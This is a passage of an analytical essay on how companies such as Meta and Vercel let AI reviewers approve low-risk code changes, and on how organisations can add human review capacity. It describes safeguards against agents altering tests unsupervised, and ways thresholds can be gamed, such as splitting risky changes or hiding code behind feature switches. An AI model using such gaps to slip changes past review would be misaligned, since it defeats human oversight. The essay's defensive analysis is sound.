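RADAR first classifies each change by who or what wrote it. Some come from programs that make the same fully specified edit in many places, such as replacing an old function name with a new one. Others come from AI tools that make bulk edits, or from RACER, Meta's coding agent for maintenance. RACER follows runbooks, each a set of instructions for one type of job, such as deleting unused code. The rest come from people.

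| Source | AI review of each change | Default risk threshold | Check on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed edits by a program | No | None | People approve the edit once, for every place it applies |
| AI bulk edits | Yes | Safest 20% | People approve the tool's configuration |
| RACER runbook | Yes | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Clean record over 60 days |
| Person | Yes | Safest 5% | Suitable job or experience, and a team on call for problems |

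Eligibility rules then exclude some changes whatever their score. RADAR won't approve changes to open-source code, to code covered by financial reporting law, or to anything that needs additional reviewers. It also excludes people's drafts and changes that a reviewer has already rejected.

Next, a change must pass a risk-score threshold, which each organisation within Meta can choose for itself. A threshold of 20% means that only the fifth of changes with the lowest scores can continue. An AI reviewer then reads the code and classifies each edit as either a type that Meta considers safe, such as formatting or added tests, or a warning sign, such as a logic error or security flaw. It approves a change only if every edit is of a safe type and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

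RADAR also applies deterministic checks, which always give the same answer for the same code. For people's changes, automated builds and tests must have acceptable results, and the code must not contain certain phrases or touch certain files. If a person's change passes all the checks, the author can merge it at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. Changes that meet stricter criteria can skip the later review too. Approved changes from bots wait for a set time before merging, so that a person can still reject them.

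Each runbook has a daily cap, set between 10 and 2,000 changes, which limits the damage if it goes wrong. A denylist permanently blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. RADAR also blocks any runbook with a word such as "test" in its name, so that an agent can't alter the tests without supervision.

A runbook's record matters because all its changes follow the same instructions. If one change deletes code that is still in use, the next hundred may do the same. Over a 60-day period, a runbook must have caused no incidents, had few changes reverted or rejected by people, and merged a minimum number of changes. Two runbooks that make identical edits can get different treatment if one has a worse record.

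But a clean record proves little when incidents are rare. If n changes from a runbook are merged without an incident, its true incident rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that a runbook's changes cause incidents less often than the average change did in 2023 would take about 1,800 merged changes without an incident. The record also becomes weaker evidence when someone edits the runbook's instructions or updates the model that follows them.

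### What RADAR's results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Most recently, it approved 60.31% of eligible changes. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often.

RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these ratios don't compare automated review with human review. Suppose low-risk changes cause an incident once in 10,000 times and other changes once in 200, whoever reviews them. The ratio would be one fiftieth even if automated review had no effect. In the 2023 data, the lower-scoring half of changes went through normal review and caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the other half. RADAR has several more filters, so we would expect a lower ratio.

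Adams and colleagues also had experts examine the incidents. A footnote, which is unclearly worded, appears to mean that the experts thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If that is what it means, the experts' opinion is better evidence for RADAR than the ratios are, but they were judging in hindsight.

The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. If changes reviewed by people took 330% longer than RADAR's, or 4.3 times as long, RADAR's time was 77% shorter. If they took 3.3 times as long, it was 70% shorter. Adams and colleagues don't give the times, so readers can't tell which they meant. The median time that changes spent waiting for review and in review was 35% lower.

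The researchers say they compared these times in the style of difference-in-differences, the method Chen and Stratton used. That method could account for simple changes always merging faster, but the researchers don't give the details of their model, and their results table only compares RADAR's changes with those that people reviewed. RADAR may also have shortened the queue for human review by taking easy changes out of it. If so, the comparison would understate RADAR's benefit.

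The evidence on thresholds has a bigger gap. Meta relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say that this raised the approval rate without making the software less safe. But they don't give the earlier approval rate, and the safety ratios they cite combine all 535,290 changes from before and after the threshold moved. If incidents became more common afterwards, the combined ratios might not show it.

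RADAR shows that a large company can merge hundreds of thousands of changes this way without an obvious surge in incidents, but not whether people would have caught faults in those changes.

### A closer comparison at Vercel

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how Vercel, which hosts websites, uses a language model to label each pull request as high or low risk. Any pull request that touches 100 or more files is automatically high-risk. The system approves low-risk changes, but authors can still ask a colleague for a review.

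The company reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that nobody reviewed, and two of the 513 that people did review. This comparison is fairer than Meta's because all the changes had the same label, but authors chose which ones to have reviewed and may have picked those they were less sure about. The numbers are also small. If the unreviewed changes had the same true revert rate as the reviewed ones, there would be a 7% chance of seeing no reverts among 671.

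Reviewers at Vercel also put some of the time they saved into reviewing riskier changes. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9, and the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But reviewers rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk changes, much as before. The one change that caused an incident during the trial had a high-risk label, and a person had approved it.

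*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which Meta assigned an additional reviewer to half of 15,794 changes drawn from the riskiest 5%. Authors who tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another suitable expert got a warning they could dismiss.

Changes in this group received 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more of them. The time from publication to merge rose by only 0.45%. But the time reviewers spent looking at the changes rose by less than 1%, so the trial shifted very little reading time to risky code. It also didn't measure whether the extra reviewer prevented incidents.

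### Rare faults that do great harm

Meta's score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, but expected loss also depends on how bad the incident would be. A change with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $10, while one with a 0.01% chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $1,000. A system that sorts only by probability would send the first to a reviewer and approve the second.

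Past data may contain few examples of the worst faults. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), from an unnamed large company, attributes severe incidents to causes such as subtle interactions between parts of a system and incorrect settings. These may not stand out in the changed lines.

Severe faults can also take a long time to appear. A fix that Microsoft began installing in July took down its email service for almost 24 hours in November 2026. The fix had run worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says bug undetected in data centres since July triggered worldwide outage*. Then traffic surged while 14% of the servers in one system were offline for another reason.

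IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* adds that Microsoft's tests had used different traffic and less powerful machines, and that its usual tools couldn't quickly undo a change made months earlier. A runbook that had produced such a fix in July would have had a clean 60-day record by October, though the case isn't evidence about automatic approval.

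### Large changes in harmless-looking parts

If software approves only small changes, authors have a reason to split large ones. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer service software company Intercom, describes this as an advantage. Intercom's AI reviewer approves 19% of pull requests without a person, but it refuses large ones and tells authors to break them up. Small changes are easier to undo, so splitting often improves safety.

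But splitting a change doesn't remove its overall risk. Suppose a change to the shop's checkout has a 2% chance of causing an incident and the limit for automatic approval is 0.5%. If the author divides it into ten parts with a 0.2% chance each, all ten qualify, and together they are about as risky as the original. Each part's score may also be too low, because the fault might lie in how the parts work together.

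Switches that turn features on and off make this easier. Vercel rates code as low-risk if it is behind a switch that is off, which is reasonable because customers can't reach that code yet. The shop could merge an entire new checkout this way without anyone reading it, then turn it on by editing one line. Meta found that changes to settings, as well as code, were a large cause of incidents, and is building separate models to score settings changes. A team could also score all the changes for one task together and require a person to review the whole before anyone switches it on.

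### Thresholds under pressure

A team with a long queue may be tempted to let more changes skip review. Adams and colleagues report that one organisation at Meta had set its threshold for bots so loosely that the score effectively no longer excluded any changes, and the AI reviewer had to screen them instead.

Percentile thresholds can also become less strict without anyone adjusting them. If Meta recalculates the percentiles from recent changes, half of all changes will always fall in the safest 50%, even if agents start writing riskier code. A threshold based on the estimated chance of an incident would send more changes to human reviewers when risk rises.

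Delaying a change can also be risky, particularly when it is a security fix. Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the November 2026 outages at several US banks and the National Security Agency to badly implemented patches for flaws that AI had found. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told her that staff can't always test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit known flaws before they are patched.

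Companies sometimes tighten the rules instead. After a series of outages, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. This rule depends on the engineer's level and whether they used AI, not on what the change does, so a corrected comment needs the same approval as a new payment system.

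A team can make its thresholds harder to loosen by deciding in advance who may change them and when automatic approval must stop. Before its trial began, Vercel decided to stop the trial if the revert rate reached three times its usual level. Stark writes that at the software company Ona, a named executive must approve any change to the criteria or to the AI reviewer's instructions, and switching AI models counts as a policy change.

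### Decay that no single change reveals

Some damage never causes an incident or a revert. Suppose a team automatically approves 200 changes a week, and 5% of them add a function that duplicates an existing one. Each change works, and a reviewer might let any one of them pass. After a year the codebase would have 520 unnecessary functions, but the safety measures that Meta and Vercel report would stay the same.

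Automatic approval can also reduce decay, since much of RACER's work is deleting unused code and simplifying functions. But people learn less about code they don't review. Adams and colleagues say an analysis of knowledge sharing at Meta found the trade-off favourable so far, though they report no figures from it. They warn that this may change as RADAR approves more. At Vercel, people still chose to review 43% of the low-risk changes, which the company attributes partly to teams that value sharing knowledge.

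### Auditing the changes nobody reads

A team can check its risk ratings by having an expert thoroughly inspect a random sample of automatically approved changes. Reports from users and colleagues can't replace this, because they cover only the mistakes that somebody happens to notice. Vercel, for example, has a link that engineers can use to flag wrong risk labels.

Suppose a company automatically merges 10,000 changes a month and audits 300 of them, at 40 minutes each. The audit takes 200 hours, while reading all 10,000 would take about 6,700. If the auditors find faults in six changes, the estimated fault rate is 2%, or 200 faulty changes a month. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, so the true number is probably between 90 and 430. If they find no faults, the rate is probably below about 1%.

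Auditors miss faults too. The company can estimate how many by adding changes with known faults to the sample. If the auditors catch 60% of those and find faults in 2% of the other changes, that suggests a true rate of about 3.3%. They should also record how serious each fault is.

Different samples answer different questions.

| Question | What to sample | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| How many faults get through? | Single changes that software approved | Share with faults, by seriousness |
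| Would a human reviewer have caught them? | Low-risk changes, half assigned at random to human review | Difference in faults that remain after merging |
| Are authors splitting risky work? | All the changes for one task | Risk of the whole compared with the parts |
| Is the code getting harder to maintain? | Every unread change to one area over several months | Duplicated and unused code |

The second of these would supply the comparison that RADAR's results lack. Meta could run it, because it has already assigned thousands of high-risk changes at random in the trial by Paraspatki and colleagues. The new trial would have to count faults found by later inspection, because incidents are too rare. If other changes still cause incidents at the 2023 rate, one fiftieth of that rate is about one incident in 30,000 changes, so in a trial of a few thousand there would probably be none.

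For the same reason, a random audit would probably miss a fault like Microsoft's. A company could audit a larger share of the changes to critical systems, new runbooks and changes just inside the threshold, and weight the results to estimate the overall rate. It would still need other protection against the rarest faults, such as gradual releases and a way to undo old changes quickly.

Audits can also improve the risk score. Its training data come from changes that people reviewed, so they contain few examples of what goes wrong without review. Faults that auditors find in unread changes would supply those examples. If the rate of such faults rises from one month to the next, the company can tighten its threshold before one causes an incident.

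## How organisations can add reviewing capacity

Sorting changes by risk frees review hours for the dangerous ones, but this helps only if the reviewers know the code. An organisation can give those reviewers more time or waste less of the time they have. It can also teach the code to more people, which takes longest. Some of that teaching used to happen through review without anyone planning it.

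### People who already know the code

Companies have already moved a lot of work into review. In the November version of their study, Chen and Stratton estimate that adopting agents cut coding labour by 22.7% and raised review labour by 43.4%, according to Woodruff. On those figures, a developer who used to write code for 15 hours a week and review for 4 would now write for 11.6 and review for 5.7, so about half of the time she saved on coding would go to reviewing.

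Lines of code grew by 44% over the same period, so review labour per line hardly changed. Even so, pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer. The changes may have become harder to judge, or the extra hours may have come from people who didn't know the code.

Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. He concludes that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system, which a company can't simply buy. His summary also mentions 17.2% in connection with reviewers "selected at random". This could mean that a randomly chosen colleague would know the code only 17.2% of the time, in which case companies choose their reviewers very carefully. But the two figures add up to 100%, so the second may just be the share of reviews by people who didn't know the code. There would then be no benchmark for the 82.8%, which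 would be unremarkable in a small team where everyone knows most of the code.

### Why hiring helps slowly

Hiring can lower review capacity before it raises it, because newcomers learn the code partly from its reviewers. Suppose two people at the online shop know the payment code and can together review 15 payment changes a week, and 12 arrive. By the simple queueing formula, a change takes a third of a week on average, or about 1.7 working days.

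A new colleague joins them, and her questions take as much of their time as two reviews a week. Capacity falls to 13 reviews a week and, if this goes on long enough, the average time triples to a week. Once she can review as well as they can, capacity rises to 22.5 and the average falls to half a day. If the shop had hired two people at once, capacity would have dropped to 11, and the backlog would have grown until one of them had learned enough to help.

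AI may shorten the time newcomers need to learn a codebase before they can review changes to it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79% of respondents had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and interviewees did so more often in parts of the codebase they didn't know. If this lets a newcomer judge changes to payment code after one month instead of four, it could add more capacity than faster reading would. The survey didn't measure how well people understood the code afterwards.

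Companies can also hire people who already read code well. *Coding With AI* (2025), a collection of practitioners' accounts, quotes one who says "We probably should have been interviewing for code review". An interview could show whether a candidate notices a missing case in an unfamiliar function, but she would still have to learn the shop's refund rules after joining.

### Which remedies reviewers favour

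Newman and colleagues also asked reviewers which remedies other than AI review they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. These are nine of the fourteen remedies.

| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| More context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Documenting implicit knowledge of the code | 40% | 19% |
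| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| More money or teams for review tools and processes | 19% | 11% |
| Management measures and prioritises code quality | 24% | 10% |
| Training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review norms | 22% | 3% |

Respondents could choose only remedies they had seen, so rare remedies rank low even if they work. Only 12% had seen training, and 10% of all respondents put it in their top two, so most of those who had seen it favoured it. Only about a third of those who had seen more people or hours assigned to review put that in their top two. However, fewer than 80 people had seen training, and some of them may have had few other remedies to choose from.

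The survey's two most popular remedies both ask more of authors, as many open-source projects' rules now do. People who answer as reviewers may prefer remedies that take up someone else's time. Newman and colleagues also caution that respondents' belief that a remedy helps doesn't show that it works. The survey didn't measure whether any remedy shortened a review queue or led reviewers to catch more faults.

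Implicit knowledge is what the team knows but hasn't written down, such as the fact that the shop can't refund gift cards bought through a partner. Once somebody writes it down, new reviewers and the agents that write and review code can use it. But the people who know it best have to keep it up to date, and they are usually the busiest reviewers. One interviewee also found that agents followed documented decisions more strictly than anyone had intended, which caused friction. Newman and colleagues suggest paying dedicated teams to maintain these instructions.

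### Time and credit for reviewing

The most direct way to add capacity is to reserve hours for review. A third of respondents had dealt with the volume of changes by devoting more of their time to review, and they rated this about as helpful as reviewing only selected parts of a change or covering a narrower part of the codebase.

Those hours have to come from other work. In the same survey, 28% said that reviewing affected their other responsibilities at least half the time, and one interviewee said developers keep asking him when they are supposed to do their own work. If the shop's managers reserve five hours a week per developer for review, they also have to lower delivery targets, or developers will probably skim the code to meet them. Five hours from each of ten developers is more than one full-time job, but the shop loses little if unreviewed code is already piling up.

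Long review blocks protect reviewers from interruptions, but if a team reviews only from nine to eleven, a change submitted at noon waits until the next morning. Two shorter sessions a day would shorten that wait and suit reviewers who tire quickly.

Organisations also need to give developers some reward for spending reserved hours on review, because that time leaves them with less code of their own to show. Newman and colleagues recommend making people's review work visible to their teams and citing it in performance evaluations. One interviewee thought reviews would go faster if the organisation pushed people to do them, and couldn't understand why it hadn't, given how much of a hurry it was in.

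It is hard to decide what to reward. If promotion depends on the number of reviews, reviewers can get promoted fastest by approving changes without reading them. Counting comments instead will lead them to make more remarks about variable names. A manager who knows the code could read a few of each person's reviews before an evaluation. This takes more time than counting, but it is harder to game.

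### Measuring whether reviewers catch faults

Many companies track the time from submission to merge, which gets shorter both when reviewers get better and when they stop reading the code. A count of merged changes has the same weakness. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, the count didn't show how much reviewing had shifted from people to AI.

Counting the defects reviewers find measures something closer to the purpose of review, but the count also depends on how many defects the changes contain. A reviewer who finds six in forty changes may be more careful than one who finds two, or may work with more careless authors. If authors start checking their own work properly, every reviewer's count will fall. A bonus for each defect would also encourage reviewers to report trivial ones.

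A team could get around this by planting known faults in a few ordinary changes, measuring the share that reviewers catch, and removing the faults before the merge. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

Estimating the share of faults that reviewers catch takes a fairly large sample. If they catch 12 of 20 planted faults, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. With 120 out of 200, it narrows to between 53% and 67%. At 40 minutes per review, 200 tests take 133 hours if the team creates separate changes for them, and less if it plants the faults in real changes. A company could do this once or twice a year, but a team of ten couldn't measure each of its members this way.

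Planted faults also have to resemble the mistakes agents make, such as a refund rule that is almost right. If the faults are obvious, reviewers will catch them and the team will overestimate its detection rate. And if managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers may start to see every change as a trap. It is safer to use the results to check the process, for example to find out whether reviewers catch a smaller share of planted faults when the queue is long.

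Newman and colleagues recommend using several measures together, since agents make it trivial to inflate counts of code or pull requests. One of their suggestions is to track how many people know each part of the codebase. The usual measure is the "bus factor", the number of people who would have to leave before nobody understood that part. The shop's payment code has a bus factor of two, which is a more useful warning than the size of the shop's staff.

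### Owners and rotation

Each change needs someone who will get it reviewed, and each part of the codebase needs people responsible for judging changes to it. Agents' pull requests may lack a clear owner, as ETN notes, so a company can require a named person to adopt each one before it enters the queue. This doesn't shorten the review, but it makes someone responsible for arranging it. That person also has to understand the change. One interviewee described trying to coach an agent through a pull request's author, who passed the comments along and took no responsibility for the result.

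Code owners can become bottlenecks. If one developer owns the payment code, every payment change waits while she is on holiday. She needs at least one colleague who can approve changes in her place, and that colleague can only learn the code by spending time on it.

Rotation gives people that time by having them review code outside their usual area. Their early reviews will be weaker. At Microsoft, newcomers' comments were useful about twice as often by their third review of the same code. A team might therefore get a couple of poor reviews from each new reviewer. Learning to catch a subtle error in refund code may take longer, since that is harder than writing a useful comment.

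Overloaded reviewers often specialise instead of rotating. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 30% had narrowed the range of code they review, and they considered this one of the more helpful ways to cope. Narrowing lets them work faster in the short term, but over time it leaves fewer people able to review each part of the code. A team can keep some of the speed while training more reviewers by rotating people on low-risk changes and keeping experts on the rest, or by having a newcomer review a risky change alongside its usual reviewer.

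### Settling the design before the code exists

If a reviewer spends an hour on a large change and then finds that the whole approach is wrong, most of that hour is wasted. Authors could avoid this by agreeing on the design with the reviewer first, but 44% of respondents said authors now discuss designs with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. (The text of the paper gives 56% and 15%, but its table lists those figures for a different question.) Interviewees explained that having an agent build a design is now so easy that people try it out instead of discussing it.

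Whether a discussion saves time depends on the change. Suppose it takes two people 15 minutes each.

| For every 20 changes | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review each | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| Share with the wrong design | 5% | 40% |
| Review time wasted without discussion | 40 minutes | 16 hours |
| Time spent discussing designs | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Requiring a discussion for every change would waste more time than it saved. For large changes, the requirement would save six hours, even with no other benefit, if the discussions caught every wrong design. Some teams may prefer to build first, because a working prototype can reveal problems that nobody would have thought of in a meeting. The author can then attach a short plan, as one manager in the study asks his team to do, for the reviewer to read before deciding whether to open the code.

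Thoughtworks' *The code review is dead... long live the code review* (2026) argues for replacing most review of finished code with pair or mob programming, in which two or more people work on the same code together. The consultancy imagines a group in which a senior engineer shows how to think about the problem, a junior engineer guides the work, and an agent writes most of the code.

Pairing used to take more of a second person's time than review did. If a change took eight hours to write, the second person spent eight hours on it to avoid a 40-minute review. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the second person spends one hour, nobody waits for a review, and two people know the code at the end. Pairing therefore takes less time as agents get faster, unless the agent works unsupervised for hours and the pair has to read a finished change anyway.

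But two people who have spent an hour building something together tend to make the same assumptions about it. If both misread the tax rules, neither will notice, while a colleague who sees the change fresh might. Pairs also have to be free at the same time, which was one reason companies abandoned inspection meetings. Pairing seems best suited to moderately risky changes that people can learn from, with a separate reviewer for the most dangerous ones.

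Organisations can eliminate some review work. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026) argues that reviewers should try to make their own comments obsolete. The programming language Go comes with a tool that formats code automatically, so its users no longer argue about layout in reviews. If reviewers at the shop point out the same rounding mistake five times a week, and each comment takes ten minutes, an automated check that takes four hours to write will save that much time in about five weeks. Danjou's company, Mergify, sells tools that automate merging, but his argument doesn't depend on them. The argument applies only to mistakes that someone can describe as a rule, and he acknowledges that AI reviewers can't decide whether a change is worth making.

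### What happened at Amazon

Organisations could also allow only senior engineers to approve AI-assisted work. Amazon is the best-known example, but it denies having such a rule.

In March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous software deployment. According to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes. He also mentioned a series of incidents linked to such changes, among other causes. The Decoder and other outlets repeated the rule as fact.

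Amazon gave Fortune a different account, according to Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026). The company said that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon attributed the AI-related incident to an engineer who acted on inaccurate information. It is therefore unclear whether the rule ever took effect as reported, though the outage is well established. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped or narrowed, or the note may have meant less than the reports suggested.

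At least one other company has a rule like this, according to an engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed. The rule has some advantages. Experienced engineers are more likely to foresee how a change will affect distant parts of a system, and a junior engineer who knows that a senior will read her change may prepare it better. The rule is also easy to explain after an outage.

Its main drawback is that it concentrates the work. Suppose a company has 20 senior engineers and 80 others, each of whom submits four AI-assisted changes a week, and every change needs one reviewer.

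| Reviews per person per week | Anyone may approve | Seniors must approve others' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Senior engineers | 4 | 16 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 1 |

At 40 minutes per review, a senior engineer's load rises from 2.7 hours a week to 10.7. If seniors can spare only ten hours a week, the queue keeps growing even though the company submits no more changes than before. Seniors will then have to approve some changes without reading them properly, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

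Review work can also become concentrated among a few developers without any rule requiring it. Computer Weekly's *Die versteckte Steuer auf jeden KI-generierten Merge Request*, an opinion piece, describes a client whose best-informed developers had such long review queues that reviewing became their main job. They had little time left for design, and mid-level developers couldn't take over the critical changes. This is one consultant's account of one client, but it fits the finding that most reviewers already know the code.

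A rule based on rank can also select the wrong reviewer. A senior engineer who has never worked on payments may understand a payment change less well than a mid-level developer who maintains that code every day. Organisations would do better to require approval from someone who knows the affected code, and only for risky changes. If only a quarter of the other engineers' changes needed a senior engineer's approval, each senior would review four a week.

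Companies can also lose reviewers faster than any rule can replace them. Rogelberg notes that Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January, though she doesn't connect the cuts to the outages. How much code someone writes is a poor guide to how much review capacity a company would lose by cutting their job.

### Training the next reviewers

The senior approval rule in the example leaves everyone else with one review a week instead of four. With less practice, they take longer to become ready to share the seniors' work.

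Authors have learned from the comments they got in review, and reviewers have learned the code by reading it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that review now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Half said that it had become less valuable for learning new ways to write code, and 28% disagreed. One interviewee used to see his reviews as a way to develop great engineers, but now said "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs".

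Respondents were more divided on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the codebase. 43% said it had and 38% disagreed, which isn't a significant difference. So reviewers may still be learning about the system from review, while authors learn less about programming from it.

Monperrus sees less of a problem because he thinks agents can pass on knowledge more cheaply than human reviewers can. He is probably right about programming techniques. A junior developer can ask an agent why her code is slow and get an answer at any hour. Thoughtworks agrees that agents can handle this kind of correction and wants senior engineers to teach people how to frame a problem, compare designs and question what the product is supposed to do. An agent can discuss those things too, but it may not have information about why the team rejected the same idea two years ago or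 which mistakes have cost the company money.

A team can rebuild some of this training deliberately. A junior developer could review two changes a week before seeing the experienced reviewer's comments, then spend ten minutes per change discussing with him what each of them missed. This would take about an hour and forty minutes of her week and twenty minutes of his. After 15 weeks she would have reviewed three changes in each of ten parts of the codebase, which is as much experience as the Microsoft newcomers had when their comments improved.

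Those newcomers also wrote their own code, and a developer who has always worked with agents may need longer. Only 209 (8%) of the people Newman and colleagues surveyed had started reviewing after AI-assisted coding began, and the researchers say it is largely unknown whether such reviewers build the same knowledge of a codebase.
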